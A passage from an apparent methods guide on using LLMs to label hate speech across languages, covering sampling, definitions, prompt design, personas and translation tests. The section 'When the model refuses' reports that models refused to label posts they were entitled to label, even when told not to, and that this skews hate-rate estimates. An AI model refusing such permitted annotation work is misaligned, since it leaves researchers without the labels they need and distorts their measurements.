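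| Sample | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random Portuguese tweets | 0.11% | 9% |
| Random French tweets | 0.60% | 35% |
| A keyword sample like that of Davidson and colleagues | 5% | 83% |
| A test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts | 50% | 99% |

The precision figures alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the annotator reads French much better than Portuguese, or that it is nearly perfect. In practice, the false positive rate would also vary between the samples.

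The label rates would also be misleading, because this annotator would label 1.5% of the French tweets and 1.1% of the Portuguese ones as hate. A nearly sixfold difference in prevalence would therefore look like a difference of less than 50%. If the annotator's false positive rate were 2% in Portuguese and 1% in French, its Portuguese label rate would rise to 2.1%, above the French rate.

This problem is older than LLM annotators. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports precision and recall of about 82% for a classifier tested on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets. The researchers warned that real feeds probably contain thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 18%, so with a thousand safe tweets for each hateful one, only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

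Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their random samples with one English prompt for all languages. The prompt defined hate speech, listed five forms of it, from threats to "subtle or implicit negativity", and told the model to answer 0 for posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. The model had high recall and very low precision, but the researchers only plot the values for each language and give no table. Across all the systems they tested, detection was worse in English than in several other European languages.

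Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they would still need a very low false positive rate. An annotator that catches 90% of hateful tweets can wrongly flag no more than about one in 180 harmless French tweets, or one in 1,000 Portuguese ones, if half of its hate labels are to be correct. The prompt's list of hateful forms may have made this harder for GPT-5.1, because it includes "subtle or implicit negativity", which is a broad category.

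In the earlier study, Tonneau and colleagues found that models' average precision, which summarises precision over all possible score cutoffs, depended heavily on the choice of test posts. The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of short posts written to test known weaknesses. They averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random HateDay tweets. Part of this fall comes from differences in how common hate is, because a model that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hate. The random tweets also contained more of the political hate that academic datasets neglect.

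Results on academic datasets were also a poor guide to which languages a model handles best. Llama3.1-8B's highest score on the academic datasets was for Indonesian, at 62.8%, but on random tweets its Indonesian score was 2.5%, sixth of the eight languages.

### Which countries' speakers a dataset represents

A dataset in English, Arabic or Spanish can represent a few countries far better than others. In their survey of datasets, Tonneau and colleagues used location tags and user profiles to locate the people who posted the tweets. Most came from the United States and the United Kingdom for English, from Jordan for Arabic, and from Chile and Spain for Spanish. Relative to their numbers of speakers, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented in the English datasets, Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic ones, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish ones. The evidence is weakest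 for English, where they could locate the writers of only 8% of the posts.

Some of this skew comes from Twitter itself. For English, the countries in the datasets closely match those of Twitter's users. The match is much weaker for Arabic and Spanish, where the dataset creators' choices explain more of the skew. The largest Arabic dataset was built by selecting users in Jordan, and a Spanish one was collected with Chilean search words. Such choices are reasonable for a study of one country, but they become a problem when someone treats the dataset as a sample of the whole language.

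A word can mean different things in different countries. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan, so a British word list would collect harmless Pakistani posts, and British annotators might label them as hateful. None of the English datasets in the survey reported where both the posts and the annotators came from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets did, and in those the locations of posts and annotators matched at least partly. In one large English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers were in Venezuela.

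The skew matters for LLM annotators even if nobody trains them on these datasets, because researchers use the same datasets to test them. Researchers can learn little from an English test set of mainly American and British tweets about how well a model recognises attacks on India's lower castes, which HateDay found only in its Indian sample. Adding more posts from the same places may not help much. Across the twelve languages and countries in HateDay, detection was better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not clearly related to the amount of labelled data. Twelve cases are too few to establish what caused the differences in detection.

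### What each kind of sample suits

| Sample | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating prevalence and precision, comparing languages | Finding many hateful examples cheaply |
| Keywords | Studying how people use certain words, finding training examples | Measuring recall on hate that avoids those words |
| Hostile accounts or topics | Studying a campaign, community or target group | Comparing languages |
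| Model scores | Finding training examples, deciding what moderators read first | Measuring that model's own recall |
| Engagement | Estimating how much hate users see | Estimating how much hate users write |
| Written posts | Testing particular weaknesses | Estimating rates of any kind |

Researchers can combine these methods, for example by labeling 5,000 random posts to estimate rates and 5,000 high-scoring posts to find more hateful examples. If they record each post's chance of selection, they can estimate the rates for the whole collection by giving more weight to posts that were less likely to be selected.

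Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Tonneau and colleagues found that 66.9% of hateful tweets in their random samples drew no reaction in the first ten minutes. Such tweets could not enter the engagement-weighted samples, so the researchers used only the random samples to estimate how common hate was. A keyword sample similarly misses every hateful post that contains none of the listed words.

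## Defining the labels and writing the instructions

The definition of hate can change a label rate as much as the choice of posts can, as the fourfold gap between the two counts of hateful German tweets showed. A researcher has to decide whose judgement the labels should reflect before writing a definition.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators are encouraged to give their own views, so the labels work like responses to an opinion survey. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view that every annotator has to apply. A platform enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive guidelines. A comparison between languages needs them too, because otherwise differences in what people consider hateful get mixed up with differences in what people post.

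Prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply one chosen view of hate speech, need more than a one-sentence definition. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 among those asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, 0.15 among those given only a short definition, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. Detailed guidelines also let outsiders see the chosen view and object to it, though no guideline covers every post.

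### One post under two definitions

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots. They broke these into 14 elements, such as the target, the motive and the exceptions. They then built new definitions from the elements, wording each element the same way every time, so the new definitions differ only in which elements they contain.

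The earlier example, "The Veldians upstairs are bloody idiots," is hateful under the broadest definition, which covers any content with malevolent intentions towards a group or an individual. A narrower definition requires that characteristics attributed to the group motivate the attack, and exempts attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Under this definition the post is only offensive, because it insults the neighbours' intelligence without indicating that their nationality is the reason.

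If 30 of the 150 offensive posts in the earlier 1,000-post example resembled the one about the neighbours, the broad definition would raise the prevalence of hate speech from 5% to 8%, even with no labelling errors.

Melis and colleagues also tested their definitions on three models from 2022 to 2024. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced missed hate and sometimes reduced false positives, depending on the model and dataset. The added detail helped most with implicit hate, such as stereotypes and coded language. Researchers therefore can't assume that a longer definition will make a model stricter or more lenient.

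### Drawing the line between hate and offence

Many definitions of hate speech use the term "protected group", but Melis and colleagues advise against basing the definition on it, because the term itself needs defining and its meaning varies with law and culture. They prefer to describe the kind of attack and, if useful, list the characteristics. Their list includes nationality and social status and ends with "or other characteristics", so what else belongs depends on the model. A closed list is safer for comparing languages, and it should include characteristics that matter in only some of the countries, such as caste.

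"Veldians are thieves" attacks people for their nationality, while "Veldia has stolen land from its neighbours" criticises a state. "Veldia is a nation of thieves" names the country but attacks its people, so a rule based only on whether the post names a country or its people would misclassify it.

Even guidelines with a clear rule can count personal insults as hateful. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, instructed annotators of Bengali comments to treat criticism of an idea as not hateful and attacks on "identity or personhood" as hateful. One of their examples of a hateful comment is "You're useless", which the three-label scheme would class as offensive. A Bengali hate rate produced with these guidelines is not comparable with an English rate that leaves out personal insults.

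**Quotation and reclaimed slurs.** "A man on the bus shouted that all Veldians are thieves, and nobody objected" reports a hateful claim without endorsing it. People also use slurs for themselves or their friends without hostility. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, told their human annotators to consider the context and intent of each tweet, and not to label it hateful just because it contained offensive words. That instruction is enough to label most quotations correctly, but reclaimed slurs are harder because a short post often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the group.

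### Merging hate with offensive language

Some researchers merge hateful and offensive texts into one class to avoid drawing a boundary between them, but this can greatly change a comparison between languages. In the smaller set of web texts described earlier, Qwen's hate rate was 2.7 times as high in English as in German. With offensive texts included, the rate was 5 times as high. In the HateDay tweets, merging would multiply the French rate by 3.5 and the Portuguese rate by 20, because there were far more offensive tweets for each hateful one in Portuguese than in French.

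Merging labels makes the task easier. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla (Bengali) comments, half of them hateful. They used six labels: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. The labels overlap on purpose, to test whether models would confuse them. For one set of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.17 with six labels to 0.75 with five and 0.91 with two. Across the models in this test, removing "offensive" helped most. The paper does not explain what happened to comments whose correct label had been removed, so some of the improvement may come from an easier set of comments.

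Collecting "hate" and "offensive" as separate labels and merging them later is safer than starting with a combined label, because researchers can't split a combined label without relabelling the posts.

### Telling the model what to do when unsure

Instructions often include a fallback label, which the annotator gives when unsure. Pramanik and colleagues had Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six platforms for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm. In cases of high ambiguity or missing context, the annotators had to answer "other" for topic, "neutral" for sentiment and "no" for the remaining two. Human annotators and all four models labelled the same 500 comments:

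| Annotator | Hateful | Sentiment "neutral" | Topic "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46 | 316 | 291 |
| Claude | 26 | 173 | 169 |
| Gemini | 11 | 460 | 390 |
| Grok | 10 | 470 | 441 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 446 | 427 |

ChatGPT found at most 20% of the comments that humans had marked hateful, and Claude at most 57%. These limits assume that all of the models' hate labels were correct. On average, the models must have missed at least 70% of the hateful comments. The paper reports an average of 79.9%, but that figure may be based on different counts. The models' hate rate is 1.85% in a diagram, while the counts in the table average 2.8%.

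Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions. The results for Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT fit that explanation, because all three overused every fallback label. But the human annotators had the same rule and still marked 46 comments as hateful. Claude also had the rule, and it used "neutral" and "other" much less often than the humans did. So the rule affects annotators differently, and Claude's low hate count may have another cause.

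The models also worked under conditions that the humans may not have shared. Their prompt included an extra instruction to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". They received the comments as a spreadsheet file and had to make four decisions about each one. They may also have interpreted slang and implied insults less accurately than Bengali speakers did.

The study cannot separate these causes, because it reports no run without the fallback rule and none in another language. Bengali text may not always lead models to answer "no". *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which tested the older model Llama 2 7B on Bengali, English, German and Hindi, reports a strong bias towards the hate label. That model and its prompts were too different from Pramanik and colleagues' to show which cause is responsible. A better test would give the same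 comments to the same models with and without the rule, in Bengali and in a checked English translation.

The fallback rule can also turn a difference in how well a model understands two languages into an apparent difference in how much hate they contain. Suppose 5% of posts in each language are hateful, and the model is unsure about a tenth of the hateful posts in the first language and half of those in the second. If it answers "no" whenever it is unsure and is otherwise correct, it will label 4.5% of posts as hate in the first language and 2.5% in the second.

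*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends giving the model an "I don't know" option. Researchers can then count the doubtful posts in each language and pass them to human speakers of that language. Pramanik and colleagues plan to try an "uncertain" label in future work.

### More detailed prompts and assigned identities

More detailed instructions do not reliably increase a model's agreement with human labels. Hasan and colleagues wrote their prompts in Bangla at four levels of detail: a single line, several sentences with a stated goal, a list of bullet points, and instructions with examples. They compared the levels on the comments about gender. The table gives kappa with the human labels for five of the 17 models when the prompt assigned the model a female identity.

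| Model | One line | Several sentences | Bullet points | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Twelve of the 17 models agreed less with the humans when given the most detailed prompt than when given the one-line prompt. If the researchers had tested only one level of detail, their ranking of the models would have depended on which level they chose.

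Hasan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not reliably better annotators, since Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed several much bigger ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparisons within a model family are more favorable to larger models. In the main test, again with the female identity, DeepSeek R1's kappa was 0.36 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly the same, at 0.73 and 0.75. The sizes given for the commercial models are estimates, and most of the models are now old. Still, the results support testing a model on the language in question before paying for a larger one.

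The assigned identities are a kind of persona, a description of a person the model should play. Hasan and colleagues told each model that it was, for example, a female annotator or a non-female annotator, and counted how many labels changed. Switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, while switching between "female" and "not female" changed 0.9% of Qwen 2.5 7B's labels.

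A model that changes few labels can still be a poor annotator. Llama 3.2 3B changed only 0.6% of its labels between the two gender identities, but its kappa with the humans was about 0.05. The share of labels a model changes can also vary between tests. Mixtral changed 0.8% of its labels between the same two identities in the main test, and 20% to 27% in the test of prompt detail.

These results extend earlier work in English. Das and colleagues assigned identities to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and found that 1.7% to 12.4% of labels changed between an identity and its opposite. But comparing opposites can miss the larger effect of which trait is mentioned. On one set of 3,003 tweets, Llama 3.1 matched 55.2% of the human labels as a Muslim annotator and 54.8% as a non-Muslim one, compared with 80.6% as an annotator with a mental disability and 80.0% as one with no disability.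 Mentioning religion instead of disability must therefore have changed at least a quarter of its labels.

Such results show only how a model's output changes when its prompt contains the words "Black", "Muslim" or "disabled", though Das and colleagues sometimes describe them as if they showed how people in those groups judge posts.

In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how personas change the label rate. GPT-3.5 labelled 43% of a set of English posts as hateful when playing an irreligious person, and 64% when playing a Black or Middle Eastern one. Invented opinions from other people had a larger effect. When the prompt said that a woman had labelled the post hateful, the rate was 72%, and when it said she had labelled it not hateful, the rate was 35%. The labels the model gave when told that 0% of annotators had found a post hateful barely agreed with those it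 gave when told that 100% had (kappa of 0.05).

Stating the language of Arabic, French, German and Hindi posts raised GPT-3.5's agreement with human annotators. Naming the country where a post was made raised agreement for the other model in the study, FlanT5-XXL, in all five countries tested. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that assigning a personality type to a model can also change its hate speech labels.

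### Definitions, examples and step-by-step reasoning

The evidence on whether definitions help is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on what they cover. With Llama 2 7B, defining hate speech alone made almost no difference, while defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised the F1 score by an average of 7%. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) compared 16 prompt designs on four tasks, including toxicity. Definitions made ChatGPT more accurate. For most models and tasks, asking for a numerical score instead of a label made the models less accurate and less likely to follow the instructions.

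Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tested prompts with definitions, role-play, examples and step-by-step reasoning in eight languages. Adding examples improved Qwen 2.5 7B's labels in German but worsened them in Arabic. Its best macro-F1 in German rose from 50% without examples to 78% with five examples and a definition, while its best score in Arabic fell from 71% to 67%.

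Step-by-step reasoning showed a similar pattern. For both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompt with examples also used reasoning for posts in Spanish, Hindi, Italian and Turkish, but not for posts in Portuguese, Arabic, French or German. On the HateCheck test posts, neither model's best prompt with examples used reasoning in any language. Each best prompt was picked from many, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

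Asking a model for confidence scores also changes its labels. In the experiment with 3,000 English tweets, Reiter and colleagues found that doing so raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of hate labels by 1.0. The scores predicted whether the model would repeat a label better than they predicted whether people would agree with that label.

### When the model refuses

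Companies train models to avoid producing hateful text, and some models then refuse to label it. Llama 2 7B refused in most cases, even when the prompt told it not to. Melis and colleagues had so many refusals from Mistral that they used software to restrict its output to the permitted labels. This guarantees an answer for every post but hides which posts the model would have refused.

Refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often nine models refused to rewrite abusive English posts in a harmless form. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and were highest on the dataset that named the most social groups. Labelling may cause fewer refusals than rewriting, but if they follow the same pattern, they will mainly affect the posts that matter most for measuring a hate rate.

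The hate rate depends on how the researcher counts posts that the model refuses to label. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 1,000 posts and labels 60 of the others as hate. The hate rate is 6.0% if the refusals count as not hateful, 6.25% if the researcher drops them, and 10.0% if they count as hate.

Refusals and other unusable answers can also vary by language. When Masud and colleagues put their question in the language of the post, GPT-3.5 gave no usable answer for 222 of 500 Arabic posts and 131 of 500 Hindi ones. On two sets of 500 English posts, it failed at most twice.

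### The language of the instructions

In those Arabic and Hindi runs, both the post and the instructions were in a language other than English, so either could have caused the failures. A researcher can give English instructions for every post, as Dang and colleagues did, or translate the instructions into the language of the post. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) isolates the effect of the instructions by keeping Russian and Ukrainian posts in their original languages and varying only the language of the prompt. The prompts were professional translations that native speakers had checked.

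Neither English nor native-language instructions are always better. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) compared the two for detecting hateful memes. On Arabic memes, switching from English to Arabic instructions cut GPT-4o mini's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.32 but left Gemini 2.5 Flash's at about 0.76. Adding one example to the prompt almost closed the gap for GPT-4o mini, which then scored 0.73 in English and 0.72 in Arabic. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) tested sentiment rather than hate speech, and found that English prompts did very slightly better than native-language ones for Sepedi and Setswana.

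English instructions sometimes work worse than translated ones, even for American material. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) found that models detected stereotypes from a US context better with Dutch prompts than with English ones. Llama scored 0.36 with Dutch instructions and 0.27 with English. The researchers suggest that safety training, which is mostly in English, interferes less when the prompt is in another language. If so, translating the instructions changes how cautious the model is as well as how well it understands the task.

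### A prompt and the reasons for it

The following instructions apply the three-label scheme to one post at a time.

> Label one social media post. Judge what the writer is doing, not which words appear. It is not an attack to quote an attack in order to report it or object to it, to criticise a government, belief or idea, or to use a slur for oneself or one's friends without hostility. Use H1 (hate) if the post openly attacks, demeans or threatens people, or calls for their exclusion, because of their ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. Use H2 (hate) if it does the same indirectly, through irony, a stereotype or a coded term. Use O1 (offensive) if the post contains an insult or profanity but neither H1 nor H2 applies. An insult is not hate just because it mentions the target's group. Use N1 (neutral) if the post can be understood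 and none of the rules above applies. Use U1 (unclear) if the post cannot be understood or its label depends on facts it does not give, but not just because the choice between two labels is close. Reply with only the rule's code, then the label.

Under these rules, "The Veldians upstairs are bloody idiots" is O1. Another researcher could count it as hate by changing one sentence of the rules. A comparison depends on writing the decision down and applying it the same way in every language.

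The list of characteristics is closed so that the model can't extend it differently in different languages. All the classes have definitions because defining only hate did little to help Llama 2. Indirect hate has its own code because models and people are most likely to disagree about it. Researchers can then calculate the hate rate with and without it. Hate and offensive language stay separate because researchers can merge them later without more labelling. The model labels posts it can't read "unclear" instead of "neutral", so that they don't lower the hate rate unnoticed.

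The model gives the code of a rule to help the researcher find rules that cause trouble. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually keep no record of which guideline led to each label. It also warns that annotators asked for both a guideline and a label may pick the label first and then find a guideline to fit, so the model gives the code first here. Even so, the code does not prove that the label is right. Hasan and colleagues found that models often gave explanations close to the human ones while choosing the wrong label.

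The prompt assigns no persona and mentions no votes or earlier labels, because these can move the hate rate by tens of percentage points. It doesn't ask for a confidence score, because asking for one would change the labels without showing whether they are right. It covers a single post because batching shifted label rates in Reiter and colleagues' experiment. The instructions go in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, and the post goes in the user prompt, as Fang and colleagues recommend. This keeps the instructions identical for every post.

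The first version of the instructions is the simplest baseline, written in English for all languages and without examples. A second version should add one example for each rule, and a third should translate the instructions into the language of the posts. Naming the post's language is also worth testing, given Masud and colleagues' results. Models that reason before answering should have the same output limit in every language.

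Testing the prompt on people helps find unclear rules, but it won't predict how a model will respond. In Reiter and colleagues' study, models labelled more tweets offensive when they judged hate and offensive language together than when they judged the two separately, while human annotators labelled fewer when they judged them together.

Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same posts. For their 3,000 tweets, the margin of error on the hate rate grew from the usual 1.7 percentage points to 17.7 when they included the variation between models and task designs. To check whether a prompt affects each language equally, a researcher can run every version of the prompt in every language. If German has a higher hate rate than English with one version and a lower rate with another, the order depends on the wording, and the report should give both results.

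## Testing whether the language of a post changes its label

If a model labels more German posts than English posts as hate, the content of the posts may be the reason. A parallel-text test rules this out by giving the model the same content in two languages and comparing its labels. Label instability is the share of posts whose label changes between the two languages.

If the translation keeps the meaning of every post, both versions have the same prevalence of hate. The difference in label rates between languages A and B is then

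label rate in A − label rate in B = prevalence × (recall in A − recall in B) + (1 − prevalence) × (false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B)

A model that makes the same errors in both languages has a difference of zero. Any other result means that the model's errors depend on the language or that the translation changed the meaning of some posts.

Label instability can be high even when a model's hate rate is the same in both languages. Suppose a model labels 80 of 1,000 posts as hate only in German and another 80 only in English. Its label instability is 16%, but its hate rate is the same in both languages because the changes cancel out. A researcher who wants to compare rates therefore has to count the changes in each direction.

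### Urdu posts and their English translations

Urdu has 246 million speakers and is written in Nastaliq, a style of the Perso-Arabic script, or in Latin letters, as Roman Urdu. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label 4,396 posts from five datasets as hate, offensive or normal. Each model was also told to translate the posts into English without softening them, and then labelled its own translations.

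| Model | Labels that changed | Harmful in English, normal in Urdu | All other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

"Harmful" here means hate or offensive. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the middle column the "missed-in-Urdu" rate. This rate is a share of all posts, so the share of harmful posts that a model missed is higher. If Qwen flagged 40% of the English translations, it labeled about a quarter of those posts normal in Urdu.

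The last column is the difference between the other two. It includes posts whose label changed between hate and offensive, and posts that a model labeled harmful in Urdu but normal in English. The paper shows the second group only as a flow in a diagram, without numbers, and describes that flow as visibly wider for Llama and Qwen than for the commercial models.

Without those numbers, the results do not show whether the models flag too little in Urdu overall. If none of Qwen's labels changed from not harmful in English to harmful in Urdu, its share of harmful labels would be 9.9 percentage points lower in Urdu than in English. If all its other label changes went in that direction, the share would be 11.8 points higher in Urdu. For GPT-4o, the range is from 2.4 points lower to 13.2 points higher.

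Some of the other changes probably come from the prompt, which defined hate as targeting "a person or group with hatred" and offensive as insulting "but not identity-based hate". A hateful attack on one person for reasons unrelated to identity fits both definitions, so a small change in wording could change the label.

About 41% of the posts were in Roman Urdu or a mix of Roman Urdu and English, and these had the lowest instability for every model. The instability rates for posts in the Urdu script (Nastaliq) must therefore be higher than the averages in the table.

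### How much of the change comes from the translation

Each model labelled its own translations, so a model that translates badly could look unstable even if it labels consistently. To check this, Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested the three commercial models on 125 posts translated by Google Translate and by NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. With Google's translations, 12.0% to 15.2% of labels changed, close to the 9.6% to 14.4% with the models' own translations. With NLLB's, 19.2% to 24.8% changed. They conclude that self-translation did not substantially inflate their results, and that NLLB's higher figures probably reflect poorer translations.

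Gemini gave different labels to the Google and NLLB translations of the same post in 23.2% of cases, although both were in English. Its labels changed less often between the Urdu original and Google's translation, in 15.2% of cases. For Claude, the figures were 13.6% and 12.0%. Much of the instability may therefore come from changes in wording rather than from Urdu itself. The sample is small, and most of these figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

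Some changes may also be random, since a model can label the same text differently on two runs. The study included 1,000 English posts as a control, but its design fixed their instability at zero, so they cannot be used to measure how often labels change by chance.

The Stuart-Maxwell test compares the overall shares of the three labels in Urdu and in English. The shares differed significantly for all five models, so the label changes did not cancel out, as purely random changes would tend to. But the test does not show how many of the changes were random.

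The researchers compared the models using McNemar's test, which counts the posts on which only one of two models changed its label. All six comparisons between a commercial model and an open one were highly significant. The paper describes the three commercial models as statistically indistinguishable on instability, but its table reports a significant difference between GPT-4o and Gemini.

The tests on the missed-in-Urdu rates are harder to trust. They show no difference between Claude's rate (3.6%) and Llama's (6.5%), but a very large one between Claude's and GPT-4o's (2.4%). With more than 4,000 posts, the first gap should be clearly significant and the second much less so. This may be because the tests measured whether two models missed the same posts, instead of whether one model missed more.

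### Which of the two labels is right

Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute the missed posts to a failure of safety behaviour that depends on the script, "not a failure of comprehension". Their argument has some merit, because a model that translates an Urdu insult into an English insult and then flags it must have extracted the hostility from the Urdu. However, translation makes the model process the whole post, while the labelling prompt requires only a one-word answer, so the model may extract less of the post's meaning when it labels it directly.

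Translation can also add hostility to a post. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* describes an Arabic meme in which someone complains during a lovers' quarrel, "You made me hate girls." The researchers explain that Arabic speakers read the phrase as harmless exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating". The literal English version looks like hatred of a protected group, and a model labelled it as hate. The measure used in the Urdu study would count this as harm that the model missed in Arabic, although the Arabic label was correct.

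Translation can remove hostility too. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) examined 126 misclassified Spanish tweets and found that ambiguous translations contributed to about a fifth of the errors. In one example, Google Translate turned the Latin American insult "pendejo" into the much milder "fool".

People who speak both languages can separate these cases by labelling each version without seeing the other. For a post that a model finds hateful in English and neutral in Urdu, their answers suggest different explanations:

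| Speakers' label for the Urdu | Speakers' label for the English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | The model missed the hate in Urdu |
| Not hate | Hate | The translation added hostility |
| Not hate | Not hate | The model overreacted to the English |
| Hate | Not hate | The model missed the hate in Urdu and overreacted to a softened translation |

The Urdu datasets already had human labels, but Kara-Isitt and colleagues do not report whether the Urdu or the English answers matched them more often. They acknowledge that their results cannot separate translation quality from consistent labelling. The human labels would be only a rough guide, because the researchers had to convert several labelling schemes into three classes. They classed all threats as hate, for example, whether or not the threats targeted a protected group.

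Stable labels can also be wrong. All five models gave the label "normal" to 1,216 posts that the original annotators had marked as hate. Nobody has reviewed these posts, but the researchers mention one that defended a religious minority, so the annotators may have made some of the errors.

### Why a model may label one language less well

A model that reads a language badly does not necessarily find less hate in it. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested models on 1,000 social media comments in each of five language groups from Ethiopia. Exactly half of the comments in each group were hateful. The precision and recall they report imply these hate rates:

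| Language of the comments | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.6% | 82.1% |
| English mixed with Ethiopian languages | 11.2% | 86.1% |
| Tigrinya | 34.6% | 95.8% |
| Amharic | 21.0% | 98.6% |
| Afaan Oromo | 7.1% | 90.3% |

In Amharic, GPT-4o labelled about 50.4% of the comments correctly and Mistral about 51.4%, both close to chance. Yet one labelled a fifth of the comments as hate and the other nearly all of them. When a model cannot read the posts, its hate rate mostly reflects its default answer. The groups did not contain translations of the same comments, so some groups may have been harder to label than others, but that would not explain why the two models' hate rates moved in opposite directions.

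The most obvious reason for a model to read a language poorly is that it had little text in that language to learn from. FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages for training language models, has 428 million documents in German and about 280,000 in Amharic. But models can still classify posts in a language with little training data. *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Marathi, an Indian language. GPT-4o correctly labelled at best 82% of the posts as hate or not hate, while a much smaller model trained on labelled Marathi posts reached 91%. Some of that advantage probably came from learning what the dataset's annotators counted as hate, which GPT-4o had little chance to do.

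Word splitting may make the shortage worse. Models tend to split words from less common languages and scripts into more and smaller tokens, which carry less meaning on their own. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu had lower instability because it shares more tokens with English than Nastaliq does, but they did not measure this. Researchers could test the effect of splitting directly by counting the tokens in each post and checking whether labels change more often when words are split into more pieces.

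The script of a post may also affect its label, but the evidence is mixed. The Urdu study compared different posts in each script, so the Roman Urdu posts may have been easier to label. In the Ethiopian study, GPT-4o found only 8.0% of the hateful comments in Afaan Oromo, which uses Latin letters, compared with 21.4% in Amharic and 31.8% in Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. Transliterating the same posts from one script to the other would separate the effect of script from that of content.

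Models can misread slang and coded terms even in languages with plenty of text. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian. One question was whether American behaviour towards Iran was "Jewlike", a derogatory term in Persian. According to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's Top AI Platforms Ignore or Deny Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the chatbots treated this as a political science question when answering in Persian and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The test covered chatbots' answers, not labels, but an annotator that fails to recognise the term would probably miss the antisemitism too.

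Knowing one language's insults may also be of limited help in another, because the targets differ. Ferrara found that in comments from Singapore, the groups under attack varied more between English, Chinese and Malay than the threats and moral ideas invoked against them. The link with language, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.25 for the targets and 0.08 for the moral ideas.

### Posts that mix languages

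Many people switch between languages within a post, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that most safety evaluations include no such text. In the Ethiopian study, GPT-4o's recall fell from 86.4% on English-only comments to 14.8% on comments that mixed English with local languages. But the two sets contained different comments, and the mixed set may have contained more veiled hate.

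A parallel test gives better evidence about language mixing, though for a small classifier instead of an LLM. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) produced versions of 3,017 labelled English texts in Tamil and in a mix of Tamil and English. The classifier, mBERT, had general training in many languages, but its training to recognise hate used only English examples. It allowed texts with a hate score below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human reviewers.

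| Version | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged | All texts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
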